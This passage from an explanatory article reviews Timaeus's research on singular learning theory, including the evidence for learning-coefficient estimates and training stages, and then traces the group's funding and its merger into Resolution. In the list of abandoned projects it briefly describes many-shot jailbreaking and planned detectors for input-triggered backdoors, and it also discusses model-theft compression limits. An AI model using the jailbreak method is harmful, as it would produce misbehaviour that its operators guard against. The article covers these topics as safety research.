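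Their main compression method rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. For each saved snapshot of a model during training, they found the smallest number of values they could use without raising the loss by more than 0.5. According to their theory, the number of bits per weight at this point should grow in proportion to the LLC. They found that the relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

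The fit is less impressive than it sounds. Urdshals and colleagues left some snapshots out of the fitted lines, and they excluded the last part of training because the original runs seemed unstable. The LLC and the number of values needed also both rise steadily during training. They report that plotting compressibility against the training step gives a similar curve, so anything else that rises smoothly during training might have passed the same test. A harder test would compare models of different complexity that had trained for equally long. Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When they simplified the weight matrices, the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model, and when they removed attention heads, the curves were too rugged to compare with the LLC.

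The estimates themselves are also doubtful. They came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. They had set the multiplier in the last step of the procedure to 30 because estimation was unstable at the value theory prescribes. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the noise raised the average loss by more than 3, over six times the increase they allowed in the compression test. The sampler was apparently visiting networks much worse than the trained one, although the LLC is defined in terms of networks that are almost as good.

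The best case for these estimates is that they rank snapshots of the same model correctly, even if the values are wrong. Researchers following how a network develops mostly need the ranking. But they have to keep the sampler's settings fixed, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes.

### Phase transitions in a toy model

The second uncertainty was about phase transitions, and the cleanest evidence comes from a network with 18 parameters. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many of the solutions the tips of the arrows form the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon solution represents all six features, while the pentagon solution drops one.

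Chen and colleagues calculated that the pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon is more accurate but more complex, and the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch to it at about 600 data points. When they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points.

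This is a success for the theory, because the formula might have failed with so little data. In ordinary training, the loss leveled off near the solutions Chen and colleagues had identified, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But they never saw training jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition for which they had the best Bayesian evidence. They suggested it may happen too rarely to observe.

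A Bayesian transition therefore need not show up in training. Chen and colleagues proposed only that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. They also started one set of runs near a poor solution to make transitions easier to observe, so the experiment can't show how common transitions are in normal training.

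### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar changes in two transformers, the kind of network used in modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off. Then they searched each stage for changes in the network's behaviour or internal structure.

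| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token (a word or part of one) tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common longer sequences and began to use position in the text |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Began to form heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads and began to learn from context |
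| Language | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became less reliable on unusually large inputs, while many weights fell to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

Some of these stages were visible in the LLC but not in the usual loss curve. Using the LLC did not require knowing what to look for, whereas a test for induction heads works only if somebody already knows that induction heads exist.

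Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and looked for matching changes afterwards, which risks seeing patterns that aren't there, because with enough measurements something will change in almost any interval. However, they reported two stages in which they found nothing, and repeat runs from different random starting points gave similar boundaries. The evidence is still a correlation in two small networks. They write in the title that degeneracy "drives" development, but they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

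The LLC fell in three of the stages, one in the language model and two in the regression model, and this is the most awkward result for the theory. The regression model kept improving on typical inputs while its LLC fell. If the estimates are right, the network was becoming simpler and more accurate at once, so these changes fail Murfet's test for a matching Bayesian transition. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of neural network development accounts for these stages.

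### Why "phase transitions" became "developmental stages"

Timaeus still considered the changes during training consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but they were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". One stage of the regression model lasted 194,000 steps. Timaeus therefore began calling the changes "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology.

The new term preserves part of the 2023 hypothesis. SLT's definition of a phase transition doesn't specify how many training steps the corresponding change should take, so a slow stage doesn't contradict the theory.

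But the hypothesis became a weaker guide for safety work. The founders had hoped for distinct events that people could use to decide when to look, but the boundaries in this experiment are lulls, and the interesting changes happen between them. The claim that training has stages is also harder to refute than the claim that it has sudden transitions, because almost any uneven curve levels off somewhere. Timaeus had predicted only that enough of the important structure would form in stages to make the approach viable. A slow stage would at least give developers more time to react, if they could work out what was forming.

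### Looking inside the network

An LLC for the whole network can show that something is changing but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) returned to the small language model and measured the LLC of one attention head at a time. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. The researchers disturbed only the weights of the head they were measuring and held the rest of the network fixed.

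The heads' curves started out similar and diverged during training. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to group the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head they had identified separately by studying what each head did. In the second layer, heads with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets, while heads with a high LLC had memorised many common sequences.

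Wang and colleagues could also change the data used to measure the LLC. Two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and found that this one mattered more for punctuation and other structural patterns. This is better evidence than a matching curve because a different method confirmed a prediction based on the measurement. However, it comes from a single small architecture, and Wang and colleagues trust only the relative order of their LLC estimates. The heads also diverged gradually, so the experiment supports the LLC as a measuring tool more than it supports the idea of sudden transitions.

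Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and complexity more directly in the January 2025 memorisation experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cited. They varied the number of regression tasks in the training data. According to Timaeus, networks trained on few tasks memorised them, networks trained on many learned the general method, and those in between learned the general method first and memorised the tasks later. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, until its added complexity outweighed its gain in accuracy.

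The researchers changed the data and the outcome changed as the theory predicts, which is stronger evidence about causes than the stage boundaries provide. The experiment also shows that examining only the finished model can miss a solution it had for much of training. But the team knew both solutions in advance, and nobody has a list of the solutions a large language model might learn.

### Tracing behaviour to the training data

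In February 2025 Timaeus was developing "susceptibilities", which measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data. The sampling method makes this possible without retraining. Some networks sampled near the trained one do slightly better on, say, legal text. If those networks also tend to differ in another measured quantity, such as the loss due to one attention head, then adding legal text to the training data would shift that quantity in a predictable direction. The size of the shift is proportional to the covariance between that quantity and performance on legal text.

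Training-data attribution is the related problem of identifying which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2025 workshop paper on attribution, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, and two papers on susceptibilities in language models, from 2025 and 2026. All three use the same family of samplers as the LLC. If these tools work, they would suit the 2025 version of the agenda well.

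They also inherit the sampler's weaknesses. In a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign. The adaptive version was safer because its failures were obvious when the step size was too large. This matters for attribution because a developer relying on an inaccurate estimate might remove the wrong data.

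### Promises about safety

In February 2025 Timaeus said it would finish two safety projects with the UK government's AI Security Institute by April. One would use SLT to tell whether a model had passed an evaluation by memorising answers or by a method that generalises. The other would study the theoretical limits of compression, which affect how easily a thief could smuggle out a model. Timaeus also wanted to measure how robust safety training is, and to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, malicious retraining and backdoors. It aimed to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within the next 6-12 months".

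*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which the Institute funded, appears to be the result of the second project, about six months late. Urdshals and colleagues proved a theorem linking the learning coefficient to the length of the shortest messages that could describe a model and its data. They present this as groundwork for future limits on how far someone could compress a particular capability. To set such a limit, a security team would need the true value of the coefficient, but the experiments support at most the ranking of the estimates. A thief who wanted only one of the model's abilities could also discard much of what the model had memorised.

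The earlier experiments provide some support for the project on memorisation. Carroll and colleagues found that the memorising solution became more complex as the number of tasks grew, and Wang and colleagues found higher coefficients in heads that had memorised more. But in both cases the researchers could identify memorisation by other means. An evaluator would have to recognise it in a model whose workings nobody understands, without a second version for comparison, which none of the experiments described here attempted.

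None of the experiments measured how deeply a model had absorbed its safety training, or used the LLC to catch a dangerous capability as it formed. They mostly studied the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Urdshals and colleagues write that their framework has yet to explain any abilities models gain afterwards through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers do much of their alignment work in that later phase.

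## Grants, staff and the move into Resolution

Timaeus started with about $143,000 in 2023 and had around $2.5 million for 2025. Resolution, the organisation it merged into, received a $160 million grant in 2026. Most of these sums appear in the funders' records.

### The six-month test of 2023

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. In the summer of 2023 Timaeus's founders posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They promised to finish analysing phase transitions in the toy model of superposition and to do similar work on induction heads. They would then look for transitions in other networks whose internal structure was already known, and compare those transitions with each network's final structure. They would produce papers and a confidential assessment of whether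 the agenda could speed up AI capabilities.

The founders did not specify a result that would count as failure. They expected the evidence to "confirm" that the agenda was viable, and they would judge that themselves. They announced success in mid-2024 in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second appeal for money. By then they counted slow developmental stages, as well as sharp transitions, as evidence for the agenda. Including both was a reasonable response to the evidence, but it changed the question that the regrantors had paid them to answer.

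Four regrantors funded the proposal: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson's (2025) review for Manifund of its past grants, explains that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He could therefore judge Hoogland using information that ordinary donors didn't have. Kidd co-directed MATS. Weinberg offered to add 10 per cent to other regrantors' contributions, and Hubinger accepted.

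Richardson puts the total at $143,200. The founders reported $142,000 in their launch announcement, and Timaeus later described its initial budget as $145,000. Rounding or a few small extra donations could explain the differences. Hoogland called this funding the first money the group had received for research. The organisers of the Berkeley summit had separately received $20,000 for their work.

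### A missed target and a second appeal

In October 2023 Timaeus said it could use another $500,000, and that it would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grant recommendations for philanthropists, soon recommended $426,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was to give another $29,400 through a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants.

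Timaeus did not meet the larger target. By mid-2024 it had secured $800,000 since its launch, including money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which was enough to last until the end of the year. It then asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to cover eight months of work on safety applications. About three-quarters of this would pay for staff and $55,000 for compute.

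It received $80,680, or 12 per cent. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, was one of its backers. He praised the team for working well together and producing a good deal in a short time, but wrote that he didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He was sceptical because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. If SLT proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move on. He also disclosed that he advised the group informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

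The appeal listed four new projects, and in August 2026 Hoogland reported what had happened to them. He attributed the changes of plan to the shortage of money and to shifting research priorities:

- **Backdoors:** Timaeus did not build its planned detector for hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Somebody else independently completed a similar project, using the Bayesian influence function.
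- **Jailbreaks:** It did not carry out its study of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving until the model does the same.
- **Evaluations:** It never published its project with the AI Security Institute on telling memorisation from generalisation, because other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas.
- **Simplicity and deception:** The conceptual work became *You Are What You Eat*. The applied work continues in *Patterning*, a 2026 paper that aims to correct biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

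### Who paid for 2025

Much larger grants arrived within months of the failed appeal. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants from January 2025, totalling $1,557,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The stated reason was that a better understanding of how models generalise "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists another $343,000 from Tallinn.

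These total $1.9 million, about $600,000 less than the $2.5 million that Timaeus said it had for 2025. Hoogland names the AI Security Institute as a funder without giving an amount, so it probably supplied some of the rest.

Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The $1.5 million grant matches Good Ventures' record. Together the two grants exceed the $2.5 million, so the $2 million grant can't have been entirely part of it. Coefficient Giving must have awarded that grant later in the year or spread it over a longer period.

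| When | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, two programmes | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Second Manifund appeal | $80,680 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Good Ventures | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund | About $2 million |

The table leaves out funders for which Timaeus gave no separate amounts. Tallinn and Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) account for about nine-tenths of the listed money up to January 2025, so Timaeus depended on very few donors despite its fairly long list of supporters.

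### Staff and pay

Timaeus launched with a core team of four, counting Murfet, and had just begun to hire research assistants. It had six people in February 2024 and the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff that summer. A year after its first progress report, it had eight people and expected to grow to as many as twelve soon. Its early 2025 advertisement for a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer fits that forecast.

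Murfet became a full-time member at about the same time. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. He was the kind of senior scientist its founders had wanted to recruit.

The posts advertised in early 2025 were full-time jobs paying $70,000 to $140,000, with health cover and five weeks' holiday. In January 2026 Timaeus instead offered hourly contracts at $50 to $100. It based these rates on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 and added about 30 per cent to make up for the lack of benefits, so a contractor working 40 hours a week all year would earn between $104,000 and $208,000. The money came from grants lasting six months to a year. Even after the largest grants it had ever received, Timaeus could not promise to keep anyone longer until it had secured more.

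By then van Wingerden had moved from operations and finance to Director of Engineering, in charge of the research engineers. Scientists reported to the project leader when working on a project, and otherwise to Murfet.

Staff time and compute also limited the research. In 2024 Timaeus had asked for $160,000 to speed up its work by hiring two more assistants and buying more compute. It explained that researchers had to spend time finding suitable sampler settings and checking the results whenever they moved to larger models.

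### Why Timaeus's leaders founded Resolution

In June 2026 four of Timaeus's leaders and three people from the AI Security Institute announced a new nonprofit called Sequent. Gietelink Oldenziel was not among them. Two weeks later the group renamed the nonprofit Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. The new name refers to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the geometric technique Watanabe used to build SLT.

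Resolution aims to give people principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that the system will be aligned. Its founders think that the mainly experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to provide this. They say they know of no single approach that is likely to succeed either, so they want to pursue a portfolio of research bets, "all of which could fail".

They gave several reasons for doing this in one large organisation. No small theoretical group had yet changed how companies train frontier models, and the founders thought there might be only a few years left to do so. They wanted AI systems to carry out much of the research, which requires engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the best models. Companies may share those models only with organisations that have strong security. A large organisation can spread the cost of security over many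 projects and can also raise money more easily.

The founders expected theory to make automation safer as well as faster. AI systems can produce plausible research that is wrong, and checking it against both a theory and an experiment catches more mistakes than either check alone. The founders were still not confident that automation would work in time. Some errors are hard to catch without the judgement that comes from long research experience, and AI systems did not yet have as much of that judgement as the best researchers.

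In arguing for combining the two teams, the founders acknowledged that SLT can't determine how a model should behave. The theory might supply "the knobs", by showing when intervening in training would most influence a model's behaviour, but they looked to scalable oversight for the settings. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly, for example by having two systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

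Learning theory might fill a gap in scalable oversight. A debate between AI systems may be safe in theory if both play the best possible strategies, but this doesn't help if training never reaches those strategies. SLT might show which strategies training is likely to find. This role is more modest than the one the founders of Timaeus had in mind in 2023, when they hoped to prevent dangerous values from forming. It is also more plausible, because a theory of learning cannot determine what people should want from AI.

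Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research directors would control their own teams and hiring, and would report to Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. The founders hoped this would preserve the focus of small groups. They did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and acknowledged that they might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere. Resolution will therefore depend partly on organisations such as Iliad to train new researchers.

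The founders at first wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million. Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for compute. The final confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the sole funder for now, which makes Resolution even more dependent on one source than Timaeus was. Resolution says it will pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

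### What became of Timaeus

Hoogland wrote in August 2026 that Timaeus "has now merged into Resolution". Its leadership and much of its staff have moved there, but it is less clear whether the two organizations have merged legally. Timaeus at first received grants through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, and later acquired its own legal entity, Timaeus Research, Inc.

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still listed that company as the recipient of general support: $369,000 from Tallinn, another $316,000 marked separately, and $144,000 from Moskovitz. Timaeus may have applied before the merger. The company could also have stayed open to hold grants and contracts after its staff moved. Neither Hoogland nor Resolution has said that the company closed.

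In early 2026 Timaeus was extending susceptibilities to language models with up to 20 billion parameters, and using them to control which structures form during training. Hoogland described the work on controlling training as continuing after the merger. SLT is now one approach among many. Resolution lists it under learning theory, alongside scalable oversight, game theory and other areas, and intends to begin with only some of these areas.

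The 2026 list also includes recommended grants for Gietelink Oldenziel's later work, which are much smaller than Resolution's. They are $20,000 for Iliad, plus $159,000 marked separately, and $170,000 for *The Alignment Journal*, probably the journal he helped announce that March.

### What funding can and cannot show

Manifund argues that its first grant to Timaeus was extraordinarily successful. It treats donations like investments in a start-up and credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. Dividing this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a "return" of 53 times. The 20 per cent is a guess, and at 5 per cent the return would be 13 times. A more basic problem is that a grant is money to spend on research, so counting it as a return treats the cost of future research as a benefit of the earlier work.

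The grants show that informed people repeatedly thought Timaeus worth backing, and that it could build and keep a team. They are weaker evidence about SLT. Richardson, like Gleave, said he was not well placed to judge the research, but he concluded that the agenda had proved worthwhile and that its central idea about phase transitions seemed to have been validated. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, since the clearest transitions came from a toy model.

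The funders' decisions were also not independent of one another. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the public support of Manifund's regrantors had helped significantly to secure later grants. If so, some of the later money reflects the judgement of the first four people, two of whom were connected to Hoogland through MATS.

Failure to raise money is just as hard to interpret. Good Ventures gave Timaeus nearly twenty times as much in January 2025 as the second Manifund appeal had brought in, and the research can't have improved that much in a few months. Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes Resolution's grant as the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. But the grant paid for a portfolio that included Irving's team and automated research as well as SLT, so its size doesn't show how much Coefficient Giving would have given for SLT alone.
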